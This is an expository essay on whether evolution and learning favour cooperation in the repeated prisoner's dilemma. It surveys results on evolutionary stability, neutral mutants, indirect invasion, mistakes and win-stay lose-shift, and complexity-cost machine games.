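# Do evolution and learning select cooperation in repeated games?

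## Why no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. The usual payoffs are T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection and S = 0 for cooperating with a defector. If the two play only once, mutual defection is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone).

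In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, and after each round another follows with probability δ, the continuation probability. At δ = 0.9 they play ten rounds on average. The end has to be uncertain because players who knew which round was the last would defect in it, which would remove any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

A strategy in this game specifies a move for every possible history of play, and a pure strategy does so without randomness. One pure strategy is to always defect (ALLD). Another is tit-for-tat (TFT), which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Both are equilibria at δ = 0.9. Two TFT players expect 30 points each, while a player who switches to ALLD against TFT gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 14. Against ALLD, ALLD earns 10 and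 TFT only 9. With these payoffs, TFT is an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 2/3, and ALLD is one at every δ.

The repeated game has infinitely many other equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough (δ close enough to 1), every feasible payoff pair that gives each player more than they can guarantee alone can be sustained in equilibrium. A player who always defects is sure of at least P, so two players might each average 3 points a round, 1.01, or anything in between. Each arrangement holds because departing from it triggers lasting defection. Equilibrium theory alone therefore predicts little, so biologists and economists have asked whether evolution or learning narrows the set of equilibria, and whether only cooperative ones remain.

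The evolutionary version replaces the two reasoning players with a large population. Individuals meet at random, and strategies that earn more leave more copies, through offspring or imitation. Let Π(A, B) be the expected payoff to strategy A against strategy B. Then A is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every other strategy M, either Π(A, A) > Π(M, A), or the two are equal and Π(A, M) > Π(M, M). Once common, an ESS does strictly better than any rare mutant. The definition of a neutrally stable strategy (NSS) replaces the last inequality with Π(A, M) ≥ Π(M, M), so mutants that do equally well may enter by drift.

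Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, argued that reciprocity can get started among defectors and resist invasion once established. Part of their evidence came from two computer tournaments. TFT won the first, which used 200-move games, against 14 other entries, most of them more elaborate. It also won the second, which had 62 entries.

### Mutants that nobody can see

Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that reciprocity is not evolutionarily stable. TFT satisfies Π(TFT, TFT) ≥ Π(M, TFT) for every mutant M, but this only makes it an equilibrium. An ESS must meet a further condition when the two sides are equal, and in a repeated game they are always equal for some mutant.

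If everyone uses the same pure strategy A, play follows one fixed path. But A also prescribes moves for histories that never occur, and a mutant M can differ from A in some of those moves and match it everywhere else. Every pairing of A and M then produces the same play, so all four payoffs are equal and A fails the strict test.

So far M has only tied with A. The tie can be broken by a rare strategy X that departs from the usual play in the first round, producing a history to which A and M respond differently. Since X can be any rule, it can be one that from then on cooperates with players who respond as M does and defects against players who respond as A does. M then earns more than A, and it spreads if X keeps appearing at a low rate.

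The proof requires players to be somewhat patient. According to *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996), Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable when δ exceeds the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). The hard case is when A defects in reply to X and M cooperates, because M may earn less in that round. If X is cooperating, M gets R instead of T in that round, then R forever, where A would get P. M does better than A overall when δ exceeds the first fraction. If X is defecting, M gets S instead of P in that round, then R forever, and does better when δ exceeds the second fraction. With the standard payoffs, the fractions are 1/2 and 1/3, so the argument works for any δ above 1/3. This range includes every δ at which TFT is an equilibrium.

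Boyd and Lorberbaum's example has TFT as the resident. The mutant is tit-for-two-tats (TF2T), which defects only after two defections in a row, and the rare third strategy is suspicious tit-for-tat (STFT), which defects first and copies from then on. At δ = 0.9 the expected totals are these:

| Earnings of | against TFT | against TF2T | against STFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| TF2T | 30 | 30 | 27 |
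| STFT | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

TFT and TF2T never defect on each other, so they earn the same payoff until an STFT player appears. TFT retaliates against STFT's opening defection, and the two then take turns exploiting each other for the rest of the match. TF2T ignores the first defection, and both players cooperate from the second round on. If one individual in a hundred plays STFT, TFT averages 29.94 and TF2T 29.97, a small difference that always favors TF2T.

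The last row of the table shows that STFT cannot invade TFT, because it earns 26.3 against TFT, less than the 30 that TFT players earn from each other. Against TF2T it earns 32, more than TF2T players earn from each other, so STFT also begins to gain once TF2T makes up about 65 per cent of the population. Cooperation does not collapse, because STFT does badly against itself. Among these three strategies, the population settles at roughly one STFT player to every eight or nine TF2T players, most of whom still cooperate most of the time. A mutant that defects in every other round would do more harm. It never defects twice in a row, so TF2T never retaliates, and the mutant earns about 40 against it.

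The argument is no more a case against cooperation than against defection. It applies to ALLD as well, whose invisible mutants include STFT.

Selten and Hammerstein made the core observation in 1984 that TF2T can enter a TFT population without changing anyone's behaviour. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) credits them with the result that no pure strategy is an ESS. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) added a rare third strategy that gives the entrant an advantage over the resident strategy it otherwise ties with. Lorberbaum extended the proof to mixed strategies in 1994.

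Bendor and Swistak (1998), in *Evolutionary Equilibria*, give two reasons why mutants with no advantage might still fill a population. First, a capacity that nobody uses may decay, and in a population of TFT players nobody has occasion to retaliate. Second, newcomers who learn by imitation see only moves and have to guess the rule behind them, so anyone who watches TFT players cooperate with each other could reasonably conclude that they always cooperate. Both reasons assume that some histories never occur and that unused capacity does not reduce payoffs. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd 1989) shows that a pure strategy can be an ESS if players sometimes make mistakes. A payoff penalty for complexity also removes some of the neutral mutants.

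### Neutral stability, and how much of it

Because no strategy is an ESS, Bendor and Swistak (1995) considered a weaker criterion, neutral stability. They found that infinitely many strategies are neutrally stable (NSS), including both cooperative and uncooperative ones. This reconciles the two earlier claims. Axelrod and Hamilton were right that no single mutant can do better than an established population of TFT players, but such a population still cannot keep every mutant out, as Boyd and Lorberbaum argued. The original difficulty returns, however, because neutral stability rules out too few strategies to narrow the possibilities much.

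Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, then compare degrees of stability by the share of the population each strategy must hold to be stable. They prove that retaliatory strategies of conditional cooperation need the smallest share. The less efficient a strategy is, meaning the less its users earn among themselves, the larger the share it needs, and pure defection needs the largest.

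If everyone plays either TFT or ALLD and δ = 0.9, TFT players earn more than ALLD players once they make up more than one seventeenth of the population. This is because the 30 points they get from each other far outweigh the single point they lose to each defector. At δ = 0.99, the threshold falls to about one in two hundred.

This is the best support that evolutionary stability gives to Axelrod's intuition. Unlike a population of defectors, a population of reciprocators can absorb a large shock. But the measure only shows whether residents can maintain a given starting share. Selection does not stop neutral mutants from lowering that share, and the mutants that replace TFT need not retaliate at all.

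### Leaving an equilibrium in two steps

Van Veelen (2007) named this weakness "indirect invasion" in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant drifts into the population and a second mutant, which could not have entered alone, gains from its presence. Van Veelen showed that for high enough δ, every strategy is vulnerable to it.

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, state the strongest version of this view. If δ is large enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and create a selective advantage for another mutant. A strategy can still be neutrally stable, but that no longer protects a population in the long run. No finite mixture of strategies is robust against this kind of invasion either.

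The standard example begins with everyone playing TFT. Always cooperate (ALLC) is a neutral mutant, because TFT and ALLC players all cooperate with one another and, at δ = 0.9, all earn 30. The proportions of the two strategies therefore drift at random. ALLD earns 14 against TFT but 50 against ALLC, so a rare defector does better than everyone else once ALLC passes 44 per cent of the population. If ALLC has almost replaced TFT by then, ALLD can take over. If a good number of TFT players remain, they will outearn the defectors once the ALLC players are gone, and cooperation can recover.

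A population can also move away from defection. STFT is neutral in a population of ALLD players because it defects first and then copies its partner, so it always defects against ALLD and against itself. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies earns 8.1 against ALLD, less than the 10 that defectors earn against each other. Against STFT it earns 27, because STFT copies its opening cooperation and both players cooperate from the second round on. This strategy begins to spread when STFT makes up about a tenth of the population.

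At these payoffs, another strategy can invade a population of defectors once neutral mutants make up 10 per cent of it, and a population of TFT players once they make up 44 per cent. These are only two of infinitely many paths, and the comparison proves nothing general, but it fits a claim in the 2010 working paper *In and out of equilibrium*. Its theorems cover paths towards both more and less cooperation, and García and van Veelen add that the nature of indirect invasions should keep the population somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average. On this account, evolution favours some cooperation on average, even though the population never settles down.

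### Simulated populations and the supply of mutants

A proof that a population can leave an equilibrium does not show how long that will take. The right pair of mutants might be so rare that, in practice, the equilibrium lasts forever. García and van Veelen (2018) address this with simulations in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

Each individual in the simulated population carries a strategy in the form of a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. Each state specifies a move and which state to enter next after each possible move by the opponent. The simulations do not limit the number of states. In every generation, the program pairs individuals at random to play the repeated game, then draws the next generation with probabilities proportional to payoff. A mutation adds or deletes a state, changes a state's move, or redirects a transition,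 so any automaton can eventually arise from any other. The payoffs differ slightly from the standard ones, with T = 4 instead of 5. The game continues after each round with probability 0.75, so it lasts four rounds on average. Each individual mutates with probability 1 in 10,000, which produces about one mutant every ten generations in a population of 1,024.

Starting from universal defection, the populations cycle between cooperation and defection. To find out why, García and van Veelen treat a population as being at a strategy when at least 90 per cent of it plays that strategy. They then check whether the strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that it does as well against itself as the best possible reply does. Large populations spend almost all their time at equilibria. In the 2016 work, indirect invasions account for more than 80 per cent of the transitions out of equilibrium when the population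 exceeds 500, and for up to 100 per cent at 1,000. Population size matters because a harmful mutant can take over a small population by luck but almost never a large one, while neutral mutants drift through at much the same rate in both.

These results also suggest why earlier simulations seemed to produce winners. Axelrod evolved strategies with a three-round memory in populations of 20, for 50 to 150 generations. David Fogel used automata with at most eight states and ran most of his experiments for 200 generations, which was long enough to see cooperation emerge but not to see whether it would last. Kristian Lindgren ran populations for up to 90,000 generations and found cycles.

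García and van Veelen also conclude that cleverer strategies will not stop the cycling, because the theory already allows for every deterministic strategy, including ones that no computer could run. They argue that the supply of mutants, meaning which new strategies tend to appear given the ones already in the population, sets the level of cooperation.

The best evidence for this comes from a much smaller model. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, study the eight pure strategies that depend only on the opponent's last move. Each strategy specifies a first move, a reply to C, and a reply to D. When any strategy can mutate into any other with equal probability, TFT is the most common over a wide range of selection strengths, and ALLD overtakes it only when selection is very strong. García and Traulsen then keep the payoffs the same but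 let a mutation change only one of the three choices. ALLD can no longer turn into TFT in a single step, since the two differ in both the first move and the reply to C, and ALLD overtakes TFT at much weaker selection.

The choice of which strategies to include can also bias the result. Many models use only ALLC, TFT and ALLD. Two of those three cooperate with themselves, so a population drifting without selection would spend two thirds of its time cooperating. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) compare these three with the full set of eight strategies and find that using only the three modestly overstates cooperation. The claim about mutants therefore has good support in small models, but for the unrestricted game it is still mostly an inference. The theorem guarantees that a population will keep changing, but how much of the time it cooperates depends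 on a mutation process that nobody has measured in a real population.

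## How rare mistakes favour cooperation, and where the argument stops

Mutants that copy a resident strategy's visible play can drift into the population only because some histories never occur. If players occasionally make unintended moves, every history eventually occurs, and a strategy's reply to each one affects its payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, used this to argue that evolution selects cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however rare the mistakes are.

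### A signal after a mistake

In *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, Maskin (2009) explains the argument with the payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −1. The game never ends, and players care only about their long-run average payoff per round. Under these assumptions, ALLD is easy to drive out. A mutant that cooperates until someone defects, and then defects forever, loses one point in its first round against ALLD, but one round doesn't change an average over infinitely many. The mutant therefore averages 0 against ALLD, the same as ALLD earns against itself, and 2 against other mutants of its kind.

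Other uncooperative strategies are harder to remove. Maskin's example is ALT, which alternates between C and D and defects forever once either player breaks the pattern. Two ALT players both cooperate in one round and both defect in the next, for an average of 1. A mutant that breaks the pattern gets at most 3 once and at most 0 in every later round, and a mutant that keeps to it earns the same as the residents. No mutant does better, so ALT resists invasion even though it earns only half of what full cooperation would yield. A cycle of one C and two Ds resists invasion in the same way and averages only 2/3. Longer runs of D bring the average as close to 0 as one likes.

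Now suppose that players make rare mistakes. Sooner or later someone breaks the pattern, and from then on two ALT players get nothing. Consider a mutant that plays like ALT until the pattern breaks and then cooperates for one round as a signal. If the partner also cooperates in that round, the mutant cooperates from then on. If not, it defects forever, just as ALT does. After a break, the mutant averages 0 against ALT, as ALT does against itself, because the failed signal lowers its payoff in only one round. Against another mutant it averages almost 2, while ALT averages 0 against the mutant, so the mutant spreads.

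### The two theorems and their assumptions

The general result covers every symmetric two-player game, meaning one in which both players have the same moves and swapping the moves swaps the payoffs. Call a pair of payoffs efficient if no other feasible pair has a larger sum, and let v be the smallest payoff that a player receives in any efficient pair. Maskin states two theorems for mistakes and discounting that are both small but positive:

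- **Lower bound:** two players who use the same evolutionarily stable strategy cannot average much less than v.
- **Existence:** for any feasible payoff u that is at least v, some evolutionarily stable strategy gives both players approximately u.

In a prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S, the only efficient pair is (R, R), so v = R. Stable strategies therefore exist, and all of them cooperate almost all the time. This leaves only one of the many payoff pairs that the folk theorem allows.

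The 1990 version has an exact lower bound but stricter assumptions, which Bernergård (2010) summarises. Players use only finitely complex strategies, which a finite automaton could carry out, and they maximise their average payoff without discounting. The probability of a mistake is infinitesimal, so strategies are compared lexicographically. The strategy that earns more without mistakes is better. If two strategies tie, the better one is the one that earns more after one mistake, then after two if they tie again, and so on.

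The proof needs finite complexity because it starts from the history after which the strategy's users do worst, and such a history must exist for a machine with finitely many states. Suppose their average payoff from that point on is below v. A mutant can then make an unexpected move as a signal, play efficiently with anyone who answers it, and otherwise go back to the resident strategy. The signal makes both players better off if it is answered, and otherwise does not lower the mutant's long-run payoff, because no history leads to a worse future than the one the mutant was already in. So even the worst continuation of a stable strategy must give an average payoff of at least v, and ordinary play must give at least as much. This excludes any strategy that responds to one defection by defecting forever, even if it cooperates fully until then.

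Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the game without mistakes. Fudenberg and Maskin's result is consistent with this because they add mistakes and use a weaker criterion, a form of neutral stability.

### When the signal has a price

Boyd showed in 1989 that mistakes allow a pure strategy to be an ESS, but this result is less encouraging for cooperation. Boyd requires the strategy to be the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Both a modified version of TFT and ALLD meet this condition. Mistakes remove the ties that let neutral mutants in, so they can protect defection as well as cooperation.

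The difference is whether a single round affects the overall payoff. A player who cooperates once against a player who always defects loses P − S. That loss disappears from an infinite average, but not from a total in which every round has some weight. TFT players therefore outearn ALLD players only above some minimum share of the population, which is one seventeenth with the standard payoffs at δ = 0.9.

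A lone mutant in a large population is below any such threshold. If players discount the future at all, the lower bound can hold only against mutants that arrive as a group with some minimum share of the population. That share shrinks towards zero as players become more patient, which is why the theorem holds in the limit. For a given δ, though, selection will not raise the first few cooperators above the threshold, so they need luck or help from another strategy to reach it.

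### Games in which inefficiency survives

Even with patient players, the lower bound does not guarantee efficient play in every game. Maskin's first example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers ballet and the other boxing. Whoever gets the preferred event receives 2 and the other receives 1. Splitting their evenings equally between the two events would give each player 1.5 on average, but v is only 1, so the theorem allows stable play with payoffs well below 1.5.

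In Maskin's other example, both players get 2 if both choose move d, while pairing moves a and b gives one player 4 and the other 1. Efficient payoffs sum to 5, so playing d forever loses the pair a point every round. A strategy of always playing d can still be stable if anyone who abandons d alone gets 1 in every later round while the other player gets 4. Because this punishment is efficient, a mutant cannot then propose an arrangement that is better for both players. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, endless mutual defection always leaves something for a signalling mutant to gain. Fudenberg and Maskin's case for cooperation depends on this feature of the prisoner's dilemma and does not extend to repeated games in general.

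### Win-stay, lose-shift

A stable cooperative strategy has to recover from mistakes without becoming easy to exploit. Maskin's example is win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), also called Pavlov. It cooperates in the first round, repeats its last move after a payoff of T or R, and changes its move after P or S. In other words, it cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round. Here is how a pair of WSLS players and a pair of TFT players respond when one of them defects by mistake:

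| Round | Two WSLS players | Two TFT players |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | C, C | C, C |
| First player defects by mistake | D, C | D, C |
| 1 round later | D, D | C, D |
| 2 rounds later | C, C | D, C |
| 3 rounds later | C, C | C, D |

After the mistake, the WSLS player who defected has received T, so it defects again. The partner has received S, so it switches to defection. Both then receive P and switch back to cooperation.

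The TFT players keep taking turns to exploit each other until someone makes another mistake, which is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to start a run of mutual defection. A further mistake in either phase brings the alternation back. Over a long game, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half with one player exploiting the other. Each player averages (T + R + P + S)/4, or 2.25 with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Rarer mistakes do not raise this average, because they make each phase longer without changing the proportions. Two WSLS players who each err in 1 per cent of rounds average about 2.95, according to the formulas in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007).

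WSLS also exploits ALLC. The two cooperate until one of them defects by mistake. From the next round on, ALLC cooperates while WSLS keeps defecting, because it receives T each time. Another mistake can return the pair to mutual cooperation, so over a long game WSLS defects about half the time. With the standard payoffs, WSLS averages about 4 and ALLC about 1.5. Since WSLS players earn nearly 3 from each other, ALLC cannot drift into their population and make it easier for defectors to invade, as it can with TFT. This protection also depends on mistakes, since without them WSLS and ALLC would always cooperate and earn the same payoff.

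Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported both advantages in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*. They simulated mixed populations under mutation and selection, using strategies that cooperate with some probability after each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Sigmund's survey *Complex Adaptive Systems and the Evolution of Reciprocation* (1998) reports that long runs usually end in lasting but not permanent periods of cooperation based on WSLS, provided that 2R > T + P. A stern retaliator such as TFT first has to displace the defectors, and WSLS then replaces the retaliator. Sigmund also stresses that the outcome of a run depends heavily on its history.

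### The price of forgiveness

The condition 2R > T + P comes from how WSLS responds to a player who always defects (ALLD). WSLS cooperates and gets S, switches to D and gets P, then switches back to C and gets S again. ALLD therefore alternates between T and P, averaging (T + P)/2. WSLS players earn R from each other, so even very patient ones can resist ALLD only if R is larger than (T + P)/2.

With the standard payoffs, both averages are exactly 3. When future rounds count for less than present ones, ALLD comes out ahead because it receives its 5 before its 1. At δ = 0.9, its expected total against WSLS is 31.05 points, compared with 30 for each of two WSLS players. Without mistakes, WSLS is an equilibrium only if δ is at least (T − R)/(R − P). This threshold is 1/2 for Maskin's payoffs but 1 for the standard ones, and δ is always below 1 in a game with an uncertain end. The strategy that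 handles mistakes best is therefore not an equilibrium in the most familiar version of the game, while TFT is one with the same payoffs if δ is at least 2/3.

WSLS can avoid this by returning to cooperation after mutual defection only with some probability x below 1. ALLD then exploits it in a fraction x/(1 + x) of rounds, which is less than half. For patient players, any such x breaks the tie at the standard payoffs in favour of cooperation, but a lower x also slows recovery from mistakes. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) point out in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that mutants with a slightly higher x can therefore spread, because they recover faster, but are easier for ALLD to invade.

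### How often win-stay, lose-shift prevails

Imhof and colleagues calculated which strategy a large population settles on when mutations are rare. A player who cooperates gives up c, and the partner gains b, so R = b − c, T = b, P = 0 and S = −c, and the condition 2R > T + P becomes b/c > 2. The game repeats forever, and players make rare mistakes. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, produces a copy that replaces a random member of the population.

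If the only strategies are ALLD and TFT, the population settles on TFT. If ALLC is added, the population spends almost all its time at ALLD. If WSLS then replaces TFT, WSLS wins only if b/c exceeds 3 under weak selection, or a somewhat higher threshold under stronger selection. The weak-selection threshold is 3 because WSLS must do better than ALLD in a population split evenly between them, where WSLS averages (b − c)/2 − c/4 and ALLD averages b/4.

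When all four strategies are present, the threshold falls to 2 at any strength of selection. TFT quickly breaks up populations of defectors, so the outcome depends on whether ALLD can invade WSLS. TFT provides the kind of help that the first cooperators need, but it never wins and soon disappears.

The result depends on the list of strategies, however. Imhof and colleagues also computed long-run shares for a population of 10,000, with and without generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which copies its partner except that it forgives some defections, in this case one in ten:

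| b/c | WSLS, without GTFT | ALLD, without GTFT | WSLS, with GTFT | ALLD, with GTFT | GTFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8% | 97.4% | 0.4% | 35.9% | 63.3% |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 92.0% | 2.0% | 30.3% | 67.4% |
| 2.5 | 96.5% | 3.4% | 94.5% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Where WSLS fails, adding one strategy can turn a population of defectors into one that mostly cooperates. The outcome also depends on how much GTFT forgives. If it forgives half of all defections, its share at b/c = 2 is only 6.1 per cent, while ALLD's is 89.1 per cent.

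Baek and colleagues included all 16 deterministic strategies that depend only on the last round, so they did not have to choose a list. They used a population of 100, a 1 per cent error rate and moderately strong selection. When c was low relative to b, WSLS held 26.0 per cent of the population in the long run and ALLD held 10.9 per cent. When c was high relative to b, WSLS held 7.8 per cent and ALLD held 26.6 per cent. ALLD gains the advantage over WSLS when c exceeds half of b, as the stability condition predicts. Sixteen equally successful strategies would each hold 6.25 per cent, so 26.0 per cent is a clear lead but far from a takeover. With stronger selection and a low c, the share of WSLS rises to almost 100 per cent.

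Cooperation depends largely on players being able to respond to their own last move. Baek and colleagues also studied the four deterministic strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, a set that includes TFT but not WSLS. Among these, ALLD was the most common, at 61.9 per cent in their main example.

WSLS also succeeds only if both players move at the same time. If they take turns, as when animals alternate in feeding each other, WSLS no longer corrects mistakes. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (2022) shows that when players alternate, some cooperative strategies that remember only the last round are equilibria, but none is evolutionarily stable. Less cooperation often evolves than with simultaneous moves, but the difference is smaller than this lack of stability suggests.

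Hand-picked strategy sets can therefore mislead. García and Traulsen warn that they can overstate cooperation, most clearly in a group game where players may contribute to a common pool, refuse or stay out. Cooperation does well if only contributors can punish and they can punish only those who refuse. It collapses if anyone can punish anyone, but recovers if those who stay out can neither punish nor be punished. García and Traulsen recommend that modellers include every strategy of the same complexity, as Baek and colleagues did, and let selection determine which ones matter. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, though, a complete list becomes unmanageable as memory grows, from 16 deterministic strategies with a memory of one round to 65,536 with a memory of two.

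## Complexity costs: the same assumption yields cooperation or permanent defection

Instead of limiting memory, a modeller can allow every finite automaton but penalize larger ones. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein 1986) introduced such a model, called the machine game. Two players each choose an automaton, and the automata then play the prisoner's dilemma forever. Each player prefers the automaton with the higher long-run average payoff and, if two earn the same, the one with fewer states. This ranking is lexicographic, so no saving in states makes up for the smallest loss in average payoff. Rubinstein interprets it as a tiny penalty for every state a player maintains, used or not, and notes that institutions and human abilities also tend to decay when nobody uses them.

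### Why a cooperative machine has to start by defecting

TFT needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. When two TFT machines meet, neither ever enters the defecting state. ALLC has only one state and also averages R against TFT, so a player facing TFT does better with ALLC. TFT is therefore not an equilibrium of the machine game. ALLC is not an equilibrium either, because ALLD earns T against it. ALLD is an equilibrium, since no machine averages more than P against it and none has fewer than one state.

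Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, show that all equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix. In the long run, the players either combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection or take turns exploiting each other. Rubinstein's earlier paper explains why this holds for a stricter kind of equilibrium. If one player changes moves while the other repeats a move, the second player is using an extra state only to count rounds and could drop it by taking the first player's change as the cue instead.

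This set is much smaller than the one the folk theorem allows, but it still includes both permanent defection and permanent cooperation. *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata* (Schlag, 1993) notes that two copies of the same machine can still earn an average payoff equal to any mixture of P and R with rational weights.

A cooperative equilibrium machine must regularly use the state with which it punishes. Schlag proves that when players discount the future and each state has a fixed cost, every machine that is an equilibrium against itself defects in the first round. The proof starts from the earliest point in a match between two copies at which the future payoff is lowest. The machine has no unused states, so a player who deviates can only send it to a state that it also visits in normal play, and none of those offers a lower future payoff. Nothing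 deters defection at this point, so the machine must already be defecting there. If this point came after the first round, the machine would have cooperated in the round before, and nothing would have deterred defection then either. This point must therefore be the first round.

Even this fails if players can replace their machines during the game, as Rubinstein allowed, because each player can discard the punishing state once the opening is over. Permanent mutual cooperation is then no longer an equilibrium. The later papers assume that players choose a machine only once.

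### A modified test of stability

Binmore and Samuelson (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in repeated games played by finite automata*, used evolution to choose among these equilibria. Let Π(A, M) now stand for the long-run average payoff to machine A against machine M. Their modified test compares a resident A with every possible mutant M:

1. Compare Π(A, A) with Π(M, A). The resident resists M if it earns more, and fails if it earns less.
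2. If these are equal, compare Π(A, M) with Π(M, M) in the same way.
3. If these are equal too, count states. The resident fails only if M has fewer.

ALLD fails this test. A TFT mutant's first-round loss against ALLD disappears from the long-run average, so both machines average P against ALLD. Against TFT, ALLD averages P and TFT averages R, so TFT can invade. TFT's extra state doesn't prevent this, because TFT already has the payoff advantage. TFT then fails the test too, because ALLC is smaller and the two machines earn the same against themselves and each other.

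Binmore and Samuelson prove that a machine can pass only if two copies of it achieve the highest possible total payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma with 2R > T + S, the two copies must therefore cooperate in every round after some opening phase. Fudenberg and Maskin reached a similar conclusion using a signalling mutant and rare mistakes, and here complexity costs take the place of mistakes. The alternating strategy ALT fails because a smaller machine that alternates without ALT's threat of permanent defection earns the same and replaces it. Van Veelen and García explain that a mutant can work out how to respond to any machine that has no idle states, while still cooperating fully with its own kind.

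### Tat-for-Tit

Binmore and Samuelson show that a population made up entirely of a two-state machine called Tat-for-Tit is viable under their test. Tat-for-Tit starts in its defecting state, stays there if the partner cooperates and moves to its cooperating state if the partner defects. From the cooperating state, it returns to defection only if the partner defects. It therefore cooperates exactly when both players made the same move in the previous round, which makes it WSLS with a defection in the first round. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, it plays as follows:

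| Partner | Tat-for-Tit's moves | Partner's moves | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tat-for-Tit | D, C, C, C, … | D, C, C, C, … | 3 |
| ALLC | D, D, D, D, … | C, C, C, C, … | 0 |
| ALLD | D, C, D, C, … | D, D, D, D, … | 2.5 |

The opening defection uses the punishing state in every match, so a player cannot drop that state to reduce complexity. ALLC, the simple machine that displaces TFT, does badly against Tat-for-Tit because it answers the opening defection with cooperation, which keeps Tat-for-Tit defecting forever.

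Tat-for-Tit resists ALLD only if 2R > T + P, the same condition that WSLS needs. With the standard payoffs, the two sides are equal and the tie goes to ALLD because it has only one state, so Tat-for-Tit is not an equilibrium.

Some mutants match Tat-for-Tit in both payoff and number of states. One, which Binmore and Samuelson call toothless, opens with D and never punishes once it is cooperating. It has two states and plays exactly like Tat-for-Tit against both itself and Tat-for-Tit, so it can enter the population by drift. A population of one machine may therefore become mixed. Machines in a mixed population may also depend on each other, since a state that is idle between two copies of one machine can be useful against another. Binmore and Samuelson extended their analysis to mixed populations for this reason, and again found that only outcomes with the highest total payoff are viable.

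### The same tie-breaker in a different order

Volij (2001), in *In defense of DEFECT*, kept the machine game and its preferences but applied the standard definition of an ESS. The only machine that passes is ALLD. Both tests begin with payoffs against the resident, and they differ in what comes next:

| Comparison | Modified test | Standard ESS test |
|---|---|---|
| First | Payoff against residents | Payoff against residents |
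| If tied | Payoff against mutants | Number of states |
| If still tied | Number of states; a tie is allowed | Payoff against mutants; the resident must earn more |

Under the standard test, a TFT mutant earns the same payoff against ALLD as ALLD does, but it loses because it has more states, so what TFT players earn from each other never counts. ALLC, the only other one-state machine, earns less against ALLD, so ALLD is stable.

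For any machine with two or more states, Volij constructs a look-alike of the same size that plays the same moves whatever its partner does. The two tie on every comparison, so the original is not an ESS. ALLD is also a better reply to the look-alike than the look-alike itself, so the original and the look-alike cannot form a stable group either.

Volij reaches the same outcome with a learning model in which machines have a maximum size. In each period, every player samples some of the others and adopts a best reply to that sample. With probability 1, everyone ends up playing ALLD. A population of TFT players reaches ALLD in two periods, because the best reply to TFT is ALLC and the best reply to ALLC is ALLD. From other starting points, reaching ALLD may require a long series of favorable chance events, and the proof gives no upper bound on the time.

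Volij objects that the modified test can select a machine that is not an equilibrium. Suppose only two machines are available. The larger one has three states and cooperates until its partner has defected twice, then defects forever. The smaller one has two states and defects until its partner cooperates, then cooperates forever. The larger machine averages R against both, while the smaller averages R against the larger but only P against itself. The modified test selects the larger machine because it does better against the smaller one than the smaller one does against itself. But if everyone uses the larger machine, each player would prefer to switch to the smaller, which earns the same with one fewer state.

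The example depends on having only two machines to choose from. In the full machine game, ALLC would earn the same payoff as the larger machine and is smaller, so the larger machine would fail the modified test too. Tat-for-Tit is an equilibrium of the full game whenever 2R > T + P. Volij shows that the modified test does not guarantee an equilibrium in every game, but this does not make it wrong to select Tat-for-Tit.

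In Volij's example, suppose that each state has a small cost k and that a share ε of the population uses the smaller machine. The larger machine's cost is higher by k, but it earns R − P more whenever it meets the smaller one, so it does better if ε(R − P) > k. With R − P = 2 and k = 0.01, this requires ε above 0.5 per cent. The payoff difference outweighs the cost difference if k shrinks to zero while ε stays fixed, as the modified test assumes, but not if ε shrinks to zero while k stays fixed, as the standard test assumes.

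In *Evolutionary Stability with Lexicographic Preferences*, Swinkels and Samuelson (2003) trace the disagreement to this order of limits. They also defend the modified test by proving that every strategy it selects is the limit of equilibria in nearby games with continuous preferences. In Volij's example, a population in which a share k/(R − P) uses the smaller machine is an equilibrium for every small k. As k falls, this population approaches one that uses only the larger machine.

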